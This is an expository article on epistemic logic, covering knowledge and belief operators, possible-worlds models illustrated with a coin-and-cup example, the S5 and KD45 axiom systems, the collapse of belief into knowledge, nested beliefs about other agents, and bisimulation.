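# Epistemic logic as a language for what agents believe about one another's beliefs

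## What epistemic logic is and how it represents information

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It adds to ordinary logic an operator for "agent a knows that" and another for "agent a believes that". An agent is anything to which it is useful to ascribe information, such as a person, a robot or a process in a computer network. Philosophers founded the subject in the middle of the twentieth century, and economists and computer scientists took it up later. These later researchers were particularly interested in groups because the operators can be nested, which lets one formula describe what Anne knows about what Bob knows.

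An example with a coin and a cup introduces the basic machinery. Anne shakes the coin in the cup and sets the cup upside down on the table. She then lifts the rim and looks at the coin, which is heads up. Bob, across the table, sees her look but cannot see the coin. All of this happens in the open, so Anne knows Bob watched her, Bob knows she knows it, and so on. The example comes from van Ditmarsch and Kooi's *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, where Bob is called Bill.

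Propositional logic can describe the coin. Let h stand for "the coin lies heads up"; then h is true. But Anne and Bob differ in what they know about h, and propositional logic has no good way to express that. One could add a letter q for "Anne knows that the coin lies heads up", but nothing in the logic would connect q to h, so q could be true while h is false.

### The language

The modeller starts by fixing a set of agents and a stock of atoms, the basic facts (like h) that the language treats as having no inner structure. The formulas are then everything that this rule generates:

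φ ::= p | ¬φ | (φ ∧ φ) | K_a φ | B_a φ

Any atom p is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ"), and, for any agent a, K_a φ ("a knows that φ") and B_a φ ("a believes that φ"). An agent's beliefs may be false. The formula φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") is short for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("if φ, then ψ") is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ.

Two combinations are very common. The formula ¬K_a ¬φ means that a considers φ possible, since a does not know it to be false. The formula K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ means that a knows *whether* φ is true, and it can hold whether φ is true or false.

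Because the rule applies to its own output, operators can be nested to any depth, and English becomes hard to follow well before the notation does. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, uses an example from the Watergate scandal in which Dean is unsure whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows about the burglary. If p stands for the burglary, d for Dean and n for Nixon, then Dean is unsure whether K_n K_d K_n p is true, which is written ¬K_d K_n K_d K_n p ∧ ¬K_d ¬K_n K_d K_n p. Most people lose track of the English sentence on first reading, whereas the formula is ugly but can be checked mechanically.

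The language also cannot express some ordinary sentences, such as "Alice knows the governor of every state", because it has no quantifiers ranging over states and people. The textbook mostly does without quantifiers, on the grounds that the simpler language covers most of the situations it studies.

### Epistemic models

The grammar defines which strings are formulas, and epistemic logic uses possible worlds to define which of them are true. A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as the chosen atoms describe it. Having information means being able to rule out worlds. For example, Anne can rule out the world in which the coin lies tails up, but Bob cannot.

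An epistemic model M = (W, R, V) has three parts:

- W is a non-empty set of possible worlds.
- R gives each agent a an accessibility relation R_a, which is a set of ordered pairs of worlds. The pair (w, v) belongs to R_a when agent a, at world w, considers v possible.
- V gives, for each atom, the set of worlds at which that atom is true.

Logicians also call this a Kripke model, after Saul Kripke. Write M, w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at world w of model M". The definition of truth goes up through the grammar one step at a time:

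- M, w ⊨ p exactly if w is in V(p).
- M, w ⊨ ¬φ exactly if φ is not true at w.
- M, w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly if φ and ψ are both true at w.
- M, w ⊨ K_a φ exactly if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v such that (w, v) is in R_a.

By the last clause, agent a knows φ at w exactly when φ is true at every world a considers possible at w. The clause for B_a φ has the same form, but a model that covers both attitudes has two accessibility relations for each agent, one for knowledge and one for belief. The two relations normally obey different conditions, which give rise to S5, the standard logic of knowledge, and KD45, the standard logic of belief. In the coin example, nobody is mistaken about anything, so a single relation per agent can serve for both.

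The definition does not cover how an agent got the information or how good the agent's reasons are. *Epistemic Logic and Information Update* (Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, 2009) makes this point about its own coin model, which leaves out the agent's past experience, her emotions, and why she takes heads and tails to be the only options.

### The coin model

The model for the coin has two worlds. The coin lies heads up in w, the actual world, and tails up in v, so V(h) = {w}. In a diagram, each world is a dot with a loop for Anne and a loop for Bob, because at each world both of them consider that world possible. A line for Bob connects the two dots, but there is no such line for Anne. In symbols, R_a = {(w, w), (v, v)}, while R_b contains all four pairs.

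Before Anne looked, her relation also contained all four pairs. Her look removed two of them and left the coin as it was.

Here are four formulas, evaluated at w.

- K_a h. The only world accessible to Anne from w is w itself, and h is true there. So the formula is true: Anne knows that the coin lies heads up.
- ¬K_b h. Both w and v are accessible to Bob from w, and h is false at v. So K_b h is false at w, and its negation is true.
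- K_b(K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h). Work from the inside out, and check the bracket at each world Bob considers possible. At w, K_a h is true. At v, Anne has access only to v, where h is false, so K_a ¬h is true there. The bracket holds at both worlds, and the whole formula is true: Bob knows that Anne knows which side is up.
- K_a ¬K_b h. From w Anne has access only to w, and ¬K_b h is true at w. So Anne knows that Bob does not know that the coin lies heads up.

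K_b(K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h) is true at w, but K_b K_a h is false there because K_a h is false at v, which Bob cannot rule out. Bob knows that Anne has the answer, but he doesn't know what it is.

Although Anne has ruled out v, the model must keep it because Bob hasn't, and Anne's knowledge about Bob depends on it. If we deleted v, K_b h would become true at w. A model can even need a world that every agent has ruled out. *A Model for Knowledge* considers a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Players 1 and 2 draw one each, and the remaining card lies face down, so there are six possible deals. Suppose the actual deal is (A, B), meaning that player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. Both players can rule out the deal (B, C) by looking at their own cards. The model still needs (B, C), because player 1 considers (A, C) possible, and at (A, C) player 2 would consider (B, C) possible. To check the formula "player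 1 knows that player 2 does not know that player 1 holds A", we have to follow those two links and look at what holds at (B, C). A model must therefore contain every world that some chain of links reaches.

### Truth at a world, truth throughout a model, and validity

The formula K_a h is true at w and false at v. The formulas K_b(K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h) and ¬K_b h are true at both worlds. When a formula φ is true at every world of M, logicians write M ⊨ φ.

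The formula ¬K_b h is true at w in this model, but it is not a law of logic. If Bob also looks under the cup, we erase the line between the dots, and the formula becomes false at w. A formula is *valid* if it is true at every world of every model, or of every model in some stated class. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) introduces the notion with the classical law p ∨ ¬p. K_a(p ∨ ¬p) is also valid, because p ∨ ¬p is true at every world. So is K_a p ∨ ¬K_a p, which is the classical law applied to K_a p. But K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p is not valid, since Bob, before he looks, knows neither h nor ¬h. Some formulas are valid only in a restricted class of models. For example, K_a φ → φ, the principle that what an agent knows is true, holds in every model where each world is accessible from itself, but can fail in others.

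Confusing truth at a world with truth throughout a model leads to mistakes. The formula h ∧ ¬K_b h, "the coin lies heads up and Bob doesn't know it", describes the situation at the table and is true at w, but there is no model in which it is true at every world. If h held at every world, it would hold at every world accessible to Bob, so he would know it. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) uses a formula of this shape to show that truth throughout a model is too strict a requirement for describing epistemic situations.

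By the same reasoning, if φ is true throughout M, then K_a φ is also true throughout M for every agent a. Repeating this step shows that K_b K_a φ, K_a K_b K_a φ, and every longer formula of this kind are true throughout M. Anything the modeller makes true in every world therefore becomes common knowledge among the agents, whether or not the modeller intended it.

### What the modeller decides in advance

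So the choice of worlds is a substantive claim about the agents. The coin model has no atom for "Anne has looked" and doesn't need one, because Anne has looked at the coin in both worlds. For the same reason, Bob knows that she has looked.

Suppose instead that Bob left the room for a minute and cannot tell whether Anne peeked. The model now needs four worlds instead of two: heads or tails, combined with Anne having looked or not. At the two worlds where she hasn't looked, Anne cannot tell heads from tails. Bob cannot tell any of the four apart, so K_b(K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h) is now false, even if Anne did look. The two heads-up worlds agree on every atom and differ only in Anne's links, so a list of atomic facts is not enough to identify a world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives a similar example with cards. Bob leaves his card face down and steps out, and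 the model for his return has two worlds with identical cards, one in which Ann peeked and one in which she did not.

The modeler also has to choose the atoms. If h (heads) is the only atom, a coin balanced on its edge counts as ¬h, and no agent in the model can wonder about that case separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example with two atoms, one for a hen being in the yard and one for a dog being there, and an agent, Zoe, who can hear the yard but not see it. The two atoms give four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so Zoe's links join worlds that differ at most in whether the dog is there. She can't wonder about a fox, because no atom represents one. The standard setup limits what agents can think about to what the atoms cover, and it assumes that every agent is aware of every atom. It therefore can't represent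 an agent who is unaware of some atom or who later learns a concept outside the original list.

How much to include is a matter of judgement. *A Model for Knowledge* recommends including everything relevant and leaving out facts that have no bearing on the problem or are common knowledge, since repeating common knowledge at every world adds nothing.

Even a careful model of a story settles more than the story does, because every formula is either true or false at a given world of a model. If the story says only that Anne knows h, it leaves open whether Bob knows h, but any single world of a model settles the question. A formula follows from the story if it holds wherever the story is true, across all models. For this reason, *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* specifies a situation by a set of formulas and uses a single model only when one matches the set exactly. Most of the field still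 works with particular models, which are easy to draw and compute with, but the extra assumptions they introduce are easy to miss.

### Where the logic came from

Medieval logicians studied rules for "knows", and the English philosopher Ralph Strode set out a general system of them in 1387. Modern epistemic logic began with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which used possible worlds to interpret the operators for knowledge and belief. Most people name Hintikka as the founder, but Baltag and colleagues report that he credited von Wright. Philosophers spent much of the 1960s proposing axioms for knowledge and criticizing each other's, nearly always for one agent at a time.

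The extension to groups of agents came largely from outside philosophy. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann published an analysis of knowledge that uses no formulas. An event is a set of worlds, and each agent's information divides the worlds into cells. The agent knows an event at w if the whole cell containing w lies inside the event. For the coin, Anne's cells are {w} and {v}, Bob's only cell is {w, v}, and "heads" is the event {w}. Anne's cell at w lies inside the event and Bob's does not, so at w Anne knows the coin landed heads and Bob does not, the same result as the truth clause gives. The two approaches agree whenever the accessibility relations divide the worlds into cells. In artificial intelligence, Robert Moore was using the logic by 1977 to reason about what an agent must know in order to act. A conference on reasoning about knowledge, first held in 1986, brought the economists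 and AI researchers together with the philosophers.

The 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi collected more than a decade of this work. Its opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, explains that interest shifted to how agents' knowledge interacts, because this is what matters in a conversation, a negotiation or a computer network. It adds that for some purposes it is useful to ascribe knowledge even to a wire. The four do not think there is a single correct account of knowledge, so they do not defend their definition as one, and they expect different applications to call for different notions.

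## Knowledge and belief as two operators

The modeller distinguishes knowledge from belief by placing different conditions on their accessibility relations. Each condition matches an axiom, a formula pattern that holds for every φ.

### The axioms and their conditions

The table gives six axioms for knowledge. Replacing every K_a with B_a gives the versions for belief. The axioms' names are historical, and the axioms K and B are not the operators K_a and B_a.

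| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on R_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | If a knows that φ implies ψ, and knows φ, then a knows ψ | None |
| T | K_a φ → φ | What a knows is true | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| D | K_a φ → ¬K_a ¬φ | If a knows φ, a does not also know ¬φ | Serial: from every world, at least one world is accessible |
| 4 | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | If a knows φ, a knows that a knows it | Transitive: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
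| B | φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ | If φ is true, a knows that a considers φ possible | Symmetric: if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v |
| 5 | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | If a does not know φ, a knows that a does not know it | Euclidean: if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |

A frame is a model's worlds and links without V, the part that fixes which atoms are true at which worlds. An axiom matches a condition on the links if the frames that meet the condition are exactly those where the axiom holds at every world for every possible V.

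To prove the claim for T, suppose first that every world is accessible from itself and that K_a φ is true at w. Then φ is true at every world accessible from w, including w itself, so T holds. Now suppose instead that some world w is not accessible from itself. Choose V so that the atom p is true everywhere except at w. Since w is not among the worlds accessible from w, p is true at all of them, and so K_a p is true at w. But p is false at w, so T fails.

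The second half of the proof works only if V can be chosen freely. In a model with two worlds that agree on every atom, each accessible only from the other, every formula has the same truth value at both worlds. Whatever a knows at one world is therefore true at both, so T holds throughout the model, although neither world is accessible from itself.

Axiom K holds without any condition on the accessibility relation, because if φ → ψ and φ are both true at every accessible world, then so is ψ. Anyone who uses possible worlds therefore has to accept K, along with the rule that agents know every valid formula. Together, these imply that agents know every logical consequence of what they know.

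S5, the standard logic of knowledge, adds axioms K, T and 5 and the necessitation rule to propositional logic. Axioms B and 4 then follow, because an accessibility relation R_a that is reflexive and Euclidean is also symmetric and transitive. If v is accessible from w, then since w is also accessible from itself, the Euclidean condition makes w accessible from v, so R_a is symmetric. If u is also accessible from v, then w and u are both accessible from v, which makes u accessible from w, so R_a is transitive. Such a relation divides the worlds into cells, like the ones in Aumann's analysis.

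KD45, the standard logic of belief, has the axioms K, D, 4 and 5 and the necessitation rule. T is stronger than D because every reflexive relation is serial. Adding T to KD45 gives S5.

### Knowledge as indistinguishability

On one reading of the links, two worlds are linked for an agent when the agent has the same information in both and so cannot tell them apart. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, which gives S5. In the coin example, Bob has the same information whether the coin lies heads up or tails up. He does not know h in either world, so he knows that he does not know it, as axiom 5 requires.

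The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the indistinguishability reading implies S5, but not the reverse. S5 requires only that the links form cells, whatever the links mean.

### False but consistent belief

Under T, everything an agent believes is true, so a logic of belief has to drop it. Suppose Bob wrongly believes that the coin lies tails up. As before, w is the actual world, with heads up, and v has tails up. For belief, let v be the only world accessible to Bob from either w or v. Then B_b ¬h is true at w, although h is also true there. The relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, so it meets the conditions for KD45. Herzig's (2017) course slides, *Epistemic logics*, include a model of the same shape for a child who has mud on its forehead but believes that it is clean.

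Bob's belief is false but consistent, because the accessibility relation is serial. If no world were accessible from w, every formula would be vacuously true at every accessible world, and Bob would believe both h and ¬h. Axiom D rules this out. A modeller who changes the links to represent new information has to check that the relation is still serial, because news that contradicts a firm belief can remove the last accessible world.

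Bob also believes that his beliefs are true, so his error looks like knowledge to him. By the Euclidean condition, any world accessible from some world is accessible from itself, so B_b φ → φ holds at every world Bob considers possible.

Belief in this sense is conviction, which is much stronger than thinking something likely. Herzig contrasts it with a weaker notion, on which an agent believes φ if φ is more probable than ¬φ. For example, a roll of a fair die is more likely than not to be at most 4, and more likely than not to be at least 3, but the chance that both hold is one in three. On the weaker notion, an agent would believe each claim and disbelieve their conjunction. This can't happen in an epistemic model, because if two formulas are true at every accessible world, so is their conjunction.

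### Do agents know what they know?

Under axioms 4 and 5, agents have complete insight into their own knowledge. Hintikka accepted 4 and rejected 5. On his reading, the worlds accessible to an agent are those where she knows at least as much as she does now. Someone who knows φ in his sense is committed to holding on to φ whatever she learns later, so she still knows φ at every accessible world, and axiom 4 follows. But accessibility is not symmetric. A world where Bob has looked under the cup and knows h is accessible from one where he hasn't looked, but not the reverse, because without looking he knows less. Before he looks, he does not know h, but he also does not know that he doesn't, because a world where he knows h is accessible to him, so axiom 5 fails. The logic closest to Hintikka's view is S4, which has K, T and 4.

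Confident mistakes provide a simpler argument against axiom 5. *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* (Aucher 2014) gives the example of a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. Let p stand for "the seminar is on Thursday". Since p is false, she doesn't know p, and by axiom 5 she knows that she doesn't know it. But she is certain of p and, if asked, would say that she knew it. For every falsehood, T and 5 together imply that the agent knows she doesn't know it. Misperception, lies and other deception all produce counterexamples.

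Defining knowledge as true belief doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* gives a KD45 model in which knowledge, defined that way, violates axiom 5. The axiom also fails in Bob's model. At w his belief in tails is false, so he does not know ¬h. But at v, the only world he considers possible, the belief is true and counts as knowledge. So at w he believes that he knows ¬h, and therefore does not know that he doesn't know it.

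Axiom 4 has had more defenders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* connects the dispute over this axiom to a wider one about what knowledge requires. Internalists hold that a person can tell by reflection whether her evidence is good enough, which makes it plausible that someone who knows something can also know that she knows it. Externalists hold that knowledge may depend on something a person cannot check by reflection, such as whether her eyesight is reliable, so she can know something without knowing that she knows it.

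In 2000 the philosopher Timothy Williamson gave an argument against axiom 4 based on inexact perception. Suppose a woman looks at a distant tree that is 20 metres tall, and can judge its height only to within a metre. If the tree were 29 metres tall, she could not know that it was not 30. She knows this about her eyesight, and she can see that the tree is not 30 metres tall. By axiom 4, she knows that she knows it is not 30. But if the tree were 29 metres tall, she would not know that it was not 30, so she can conclude that it is not 29. The same reasoning then rules out 28, 27 and so on down to 20, the true height, and Williamson blames axiom 4 for this false conclusion.

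The axiom fails in a model whose worlds are heights in whole metres, with two heights linked if they differ by at most one. At 20 the woman has access to 19, 20 and 21, so she knows that the tree is not 22 metres tall. At 21 she does not know this, because she has access to 22. So at 20 she knows it without knowing that she knows it. The links are reflexive and symmetric but not transitive.

Aucher mentions a reply by Denis Bonnay and Paul Égré, who keep axiom 4 and change the truth clause. In their "centered semantics", a nested operator still ranges over the worlds accessible from the starting point. At world 20, evaluating "she knows that she knows" involves only worlds 19, 20 and 21, so axiom 4 holds although the links are not transitive.

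Computer scientists mostly reply that S5 was never meant to describe human knowledge. They use K_a φ to mean that φ is true in every world compatible with a's information, whether or not a could report it. Aucher cites Frans Voorbraak, whose "objective knowledge" applies even to a thermostat. On this reading, axiom 5 is a claim by an outside observer, who can see that the professor's information does not determine the day. It does not predict that she will admit ignorance.

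The same reply works for the tree if each world records both the tree's height and how it looks. The worlds where it looks the same then form a cell, and S5 holds again. Williamson could answer that the woman may not know exactly how the tree looks to her, but that objection doesn't apply to a device with a digital reading.

The reply succeeds, but if K_a stands only for information, we can no longer use it to predict what the professor will say or which day she will turn up. For that we also need B_a.

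### How belief collapses into knowledge

A logic with both operators needs principles that connect them. Two look harmless:

- K_a φ → B_a φ: what an agent knows, she also believes.
- B_a φ → B_a K_a φ: what an agent believes, she believes she knows.

The second principle suits belief in the sense of conviction, since someone who is certain of φ takes herself to know it. But if we add both principles to axiom 5 for knowledge and axiom D for belief, false belief becomes impossible. Suppose agent a believes φ without knowing it, so that B_a φ and ¬K_a φ are both true.

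1. From B_a φ we get B_a K_a φ, because she believes that she knows whatever she believes.
2. From ¬K_a φ we get K_a ¬K_a φ, by axiom 5.
3. From K_a ¬K_a φ we get B_a ¬K_a φ, because she believes whatever she knows.
4. So she believes both K_a φ and ¬K_a φ, which axiom D forbids.

An agent therefore knows everything she believes, and the two operators are equivalent. All her beliefs are also true, by axiom T. Halpern's *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996) traces the argument to the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen, who published it in 1978.

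In 1993 Wiebe van der Hoek showed that no three of the four principles are enough for the collapse, so giving up any one of them prevents it. Giving up D is the least attractive option, because the first three steps would still go through and an agent with a single false belief would believe a contradiction, and hence everything. The other three options are serious, and Bob's false belief shows the drawback of each. In all three, Bob believes at w that the coin lies tails up.

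Lenzen's approach is to give up axiom 5 for knowledge, and Herzig also identifies that axiom as the source of the problem. Suppose that for knowledge, Bob has access to both w and v from w, where the coin lies heads up, but only to v from v, where it lies tails up. At v, Bob knows that the coin lies tails up. At w, he doesn't know this, but he believes that he knows it. This is a natural model of the professor's mistake. The drawback is that the worlds no longer divide into cells, so we lose the simple reading of knowledge as indistinguishability.

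Robert Stalnaker developed this option in 2006. He added to S4 the axiom ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ, which means that if, for all a knows, she knows φ, then she knows that φ is compatible with what she knows. In the resulting logic, S4.2, he could define belief in terms of knowledge, with B_a φ short for ¬K_a ¬K_a φ. On this definition, a believes φ when, for all she knows, she knows φ. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) objects that his principles seem plausible only because they conflate what an agent's present evidence establishes with what she could come to know from evidence she does not yet have. The paper separates these two notions and uses three operators, for knowledge, knowability and belief.

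**Giving up B_a φ → B_a K_a φ** lets us keep S5. Bob's knowledge relation then links each world to both worlds, while his belief relation links each world only to v. He believes that the coin lies tails up, and he also believes that he does not know it. That sounds wrong for the professor, but it fits a program that runs on an assumption, such as "every incoming message is genuine", and keeps what follows from the assumption separate from what its data establish. Halpern is most sympathetic to this approach because such models are easy to build.

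**Halpern restricts K_a φ → B_a φ to formulas without operators.** He points out that the usual arguments for "knowledge implies belief" concern ordinary facts. Nobody has a clear idea what would justify a belief like "I do not know p", and step 3 of the collapse applies the principle to exactly that kind of formula. He therefore changes the truth clause for belief so that inside B_b only the worlds Bob believes possible count, even for evaluating K_b. Since v is the only world Bob believes possible, he believes that he knows the coin lies tails up. Outside B_b, K_b still ranges over both worlds, so he also knows that he does not know it. This lets Halpern keep S5, KD45 and the principle that agents believe they know what they believe. But Bob now knows something about himself that he does not believe, which is hard to accept unless "knows" means only "has the information".

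### Which logic for which agent

The choice depends on whether the agent can be wrong, and on whether the model has to represent its being wrong.

S5 is the right choice for a sensor that cannot err. Its reading is always correct, which gives T. The reading is also all the information the sensor has, so worlds with the same reading form a cell, which gives 4 and 5. Even a crude thermometer that shows only "above zero" or "not above zero" fits S5, because it leaves many temperatures possible but never excludes the actual one. Halpern, in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (1989), makes the same distinction for an agent who is certain of whatever has probability 1. Such an agent can be certain of a falsehood only at worlds to which it gives probability 0, so certainty obeys S5 if every world has positive probability.

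If someone can deceive the agent, the modeller should use KD45. For example, an attacker might falsify the thermometer readings that a controller relies on. An S5 model that treats those readings as knowledge cannot represent a successful attack, because by T the temperature is whatever the thermometer shows. In a KD45 model, the controller can believe that the temperature is safe when it is not. Herzig makes roughly the same distinction, using knowledge for distributed processes and belief for lies and for building artificial agents.

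A KD45 belief operator is often enough, and with only one operator, knowledge and belief cannot collapse into each other. A modeller who also wants to track what a deceivable agent's information establishes needs both operators and has to give up one of the principles that cause the collapse. If the agent treats its beliefs as working assumptions, the modeller can keep S5 for knowledge and drop B_a φ → B_a K_a φ. If the agent mistakes its errors for knowledge, as the professor does, it is more natural to drop axiom 5 for knowledge.

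## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Agents can be right or wrong about one another's mistakes. Suppose Bob again wrongly believes that the coin lies tails up, but this time Anne has seen the coin and knows about his mistake. We keep the two worlds, w (actual, heads up) and v (tails up), and Bob's belief links, which lead only to v. Anne's only link from each world is to that world itself.

The formula B_a B_b ¬h means that Anne believes that Bob believes that the coin lies tails up. To evaluate it at w, we follow Anne's links from w, then Bob's links from the worlds we reach, and check whether ¬h is true where we end up. Anne's link leads back to w and Bob's leads from w to v, where ¬h is true, so the formula is true at w. In general, B_a B_b φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world we can reach by one link for a followed by one link for b. The formula B_b B_a ¬h is also true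 at w, because Bob's link leads to v and Anne's link from v leads back to v. Bob therefore wrongly believes that Anne also believes the coin lies tails up.

The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of knowledge or belief operators nested inside one another. An atom has depth 0, negation leaves the depth unchanged, a conjunction has the depth of its deeper conjunct, and each operator adds 1. So B_a(q ∧ B_b p) has depth 2 while B_a q ∧ B_b p has depth 1, although they contain the same atoms and operators. To evaluate a formula of depth n at a world, we only need to look at worlds within n links of it.

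### How two worlds settle infinitely many beliefs

This model has two worlds and four links, one for each agent from each world, so a string of operators traces a single path. The path starts at w and stays there under Anne's operators. Bob's first operator moves it to v, where it remains because both agents' links from v lead back to v. A string of belief operators of any length followed by ¬h is therefore true at w exactly when it contains B_b. For example, B_a B_b B_a ¬h is true at w, so Anne believes that Bob believes that she believes the coin lies tails up.

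The same method determines where any formula is true in a finite model. We label each world with the truth values of the formula's atoms, then of its next larger parts, and so on up to the whole formula. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that the number of steps is at most the number of parts times the total number of worlds and links in the model. They add that the model may be large, since n atoms can require 2ⁿ worlds even for one agent.

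The drawback is that the modeller has to specify what the agents believe about one another at every level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Anne chooses up or down, Bob chooses left or right, and each player knows only their own choice. The obvious model has four worlds, one for each pair of choices, but in it Anne also knows that Bob does not know what she chose, which was not part of the story. To let Anne consider it possible that Bob has found out, the modeller has to add a fifth world in which he knows that she chose up. The larger model also has unintended consequences, such as Bob knowing that Anne does not know he will choose left.

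### Why a second agent makes a difference

In S5 with one agent, every formula with nested knowledge operators is equivalent to one without nesting. For example, K_a(p ∨ K_a q) is equivalent to K_a p ∨ K_a q, which has depth 1, because K_a q has the same truth value at every world in a cell. If K_a q is true there, both formulas are true, and if it is false, both reduce to K_a p.

This works for any formula. We rewrite what lies inside the outer operator as a conjunction of disjunctions, apply K_a to each conjunct separately, and move every part that begins with K_a or ¬K_a outside. *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) notes that the same is true of KD45, where all the worlds an agent considers possible are linked to the same worlds for that agent. With one agent and one atom p, S5 therefore distinguishes only four situations: p is true or false, and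 the agent does or does not know which. Formulas that are true in the same situations are equivalent, so there are only 16 formulas up to equivalence.

With two agents the reduction fails, because what Anne knows can differ between worlds in the same cell of Bob's partition. In the original coin scene, Bob knows that Anne knows whether h is true, so K_b(K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h) is true. But Bob does not know whether h is true, so K_b K_a h and K_b K_a ¬h are both false.

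For two agents, formulas with any fixed depth of nested knowledge operators miss some distinctions that deeper formulas can express. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove this with a row of worlds s₁, s₂, …, sₙ₊₁, in which neighbours are linked alternately for Anne and for Bob. In one version p is false everywhere, and in the other p is true only at the last world. Because that world is n links from s₁, the same formulas of depth less than n are true at s₁ in both versions. But K_a K_b K_a … ¬p, with n alternating operators, is true there only in the first version. If n is 2, both agents know ¬p at s₁ in both versions, but Anne knows that Bob knows it only in the first.

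Such differences arise in ordinary correspondence. Anne emails Bob about a dinner, and Bob reads the message. He now knows about the dinner, but Anne does not know that he does. When she reads his reply, she knows that he knows, but he does not know that she knows this. Each further message adds a level. The standard logic allows any number of levels, though *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (2023) notes that people are thought to reason only to a limited depth.

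### Knowledge is transmissible and belief is not

If Anne knows that Bob knows that the train is late, then she knows it too. Hintikka called this principle transmissibility:

K_a K_b φ → K_a φ

To prove that K_a K_b φ implies K_a φ, suppose that K_a K_b φ is true at w, and let v be any world accessible to a from w. Then K_b φ is true at v. Since the accessibility relation for knowledge is reflexive, v is accessible to b from itself, so φ is true at v. This holds for every such v, so K_a φ is true at w.

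The proof uses only the reflexivity of Bob's relation, so B_a K_b φ → B_a φ is also valid. If Anne believes that Bob *knows* φ, she believes φ herself. But if she knows only that Bob knows whether the train is late, and not which answer he has, she cannot conclude whether it is late.

The principle fails for belief. The model with Bob's mistake is a counterexample, since B_a B_b ¬h is true at w and B_a ¬h is false there. The proof fails because w is not accessible to Bob from itself. Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* uses a model of the same shape for the Sally–Anne story, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room.

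Bolander points out that an agent whose beliefs obeyed transmissibility could never ascribe an error to anyone. To ascribe one, Anne must believe ¬φ while believing that Bob believes φ:

B_a ¬φ ∧ B_a B_b φ

If B_a B_b φ → B_a φ held, she would also believe φ, and her own beliefs would be inconsistent, which seriality forbids.

The converse principle, B_a φ → B_a B_b φ, describes an agent who assumes that everyone shares her beliefs. It also excludes ascriptions of error. Suppose Anne believes ¬φ and believes that Bob believes φ. The principle gives B_a B_b ¬φ, so Anne believes that Bob believes both φ and ¬φ. Bob's beliefs are then inconsistent at every world she considers possible, which seriality also forbids.

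The two principles still describe different agents. In KD45, Bob believes that his own beliefs are true, so B_b(B_b φ → φ) is valid, and hence so is B_a B_b(B_b φ → φ). By transmissibility, it follows that B_a(B_b φ → φ), so Anne regards Bob as infallible. An agent who obeys only the converse can doubt that Bob is always right. Suppose Anne has no opinion about how the coin lies but is sure that Bob believes it lies heads up. She then has no opinion about the coin to project wrongly onto Bob, and she considers it possible that he is mistaken.

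### When two models satisfy the same formulas

Different models can make the same formulas true. In the original coin scene, Anne has looked and Bob hasn't. A modeller could also distinguish coins minted in odd and even years, even though neither player can see the year and no atom represents it. The model would then have four worlds: w₁ and w₂ with heads up, v₁ and v₂ with tails up. Anne cannot tell w₁ from w₂, or v₁ from v₂, and Bob cannot tell any of the four apart. This model makes the same formulas true as the original two-world model.

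Logicians prove this with a bisimulation, a non-empty relation between the worlds of two models. Whenever it pairs w with w′, three conditions must hold:

- The same atoms are true at w and w′.
- If v is accessible to an agent from w, then some v′ is accessible to that agent from w′, and the relation pairs v with v′.
- If v′ is accessible to an agent from w′, then some v is accessible to that agent from w, and the relation pairs v with v′.

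For the coin, we pair w with w₁ and w₂, and v with v₁ and v₂. From both w and w₁, Anne has access only to heads-up worlds, and Bob has access to both heads-up and tails-up worlds. The other pairs work in the same way.

Paired worlds satisfy the same formulas. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula, and only the step for the belief operators is not immediate. If w and w′ are paired and B_a φ is false at w, then a has access from w to some v where φ is false. By the second condition, a has access from w′ to some v′ paired with v. Since φ is shorter than B_a φ, the induction hypothesis applies, so φ is also false at v′ and B_a φ is false at w′. The third condition gives the other direction.

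The converse also holds for finite models. Suppose w and w′ satisfy the same formulas, but agent a has access from w to a world v, and no world accessible from w′ satisfies the same formulas as v. Then for each world accessible from w′, some formula is true at v and false there. Let φ be the conjunction of these formulas, which exists because there are finitely many such worlds. Agent a considers φ possible at w but not at w′, so the two worlds differ on ¬B_a ¬φ, which contradicts the assumption. Worlds w and w′ in finite models therefore satisfy the same formulas exactly when some bisimulation pairs them.

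To reduce a finite model, we first group the worlds by which atoms are true at them. We then separate two worlds in the same group if some agent has access to a group from one world but not from the other, and repeat until no group splits. Each remaining group becomes a single world. In the example with the minting years, the heads-up worlds and the tails-up worlds form two groups that never split, so four worlds become two.

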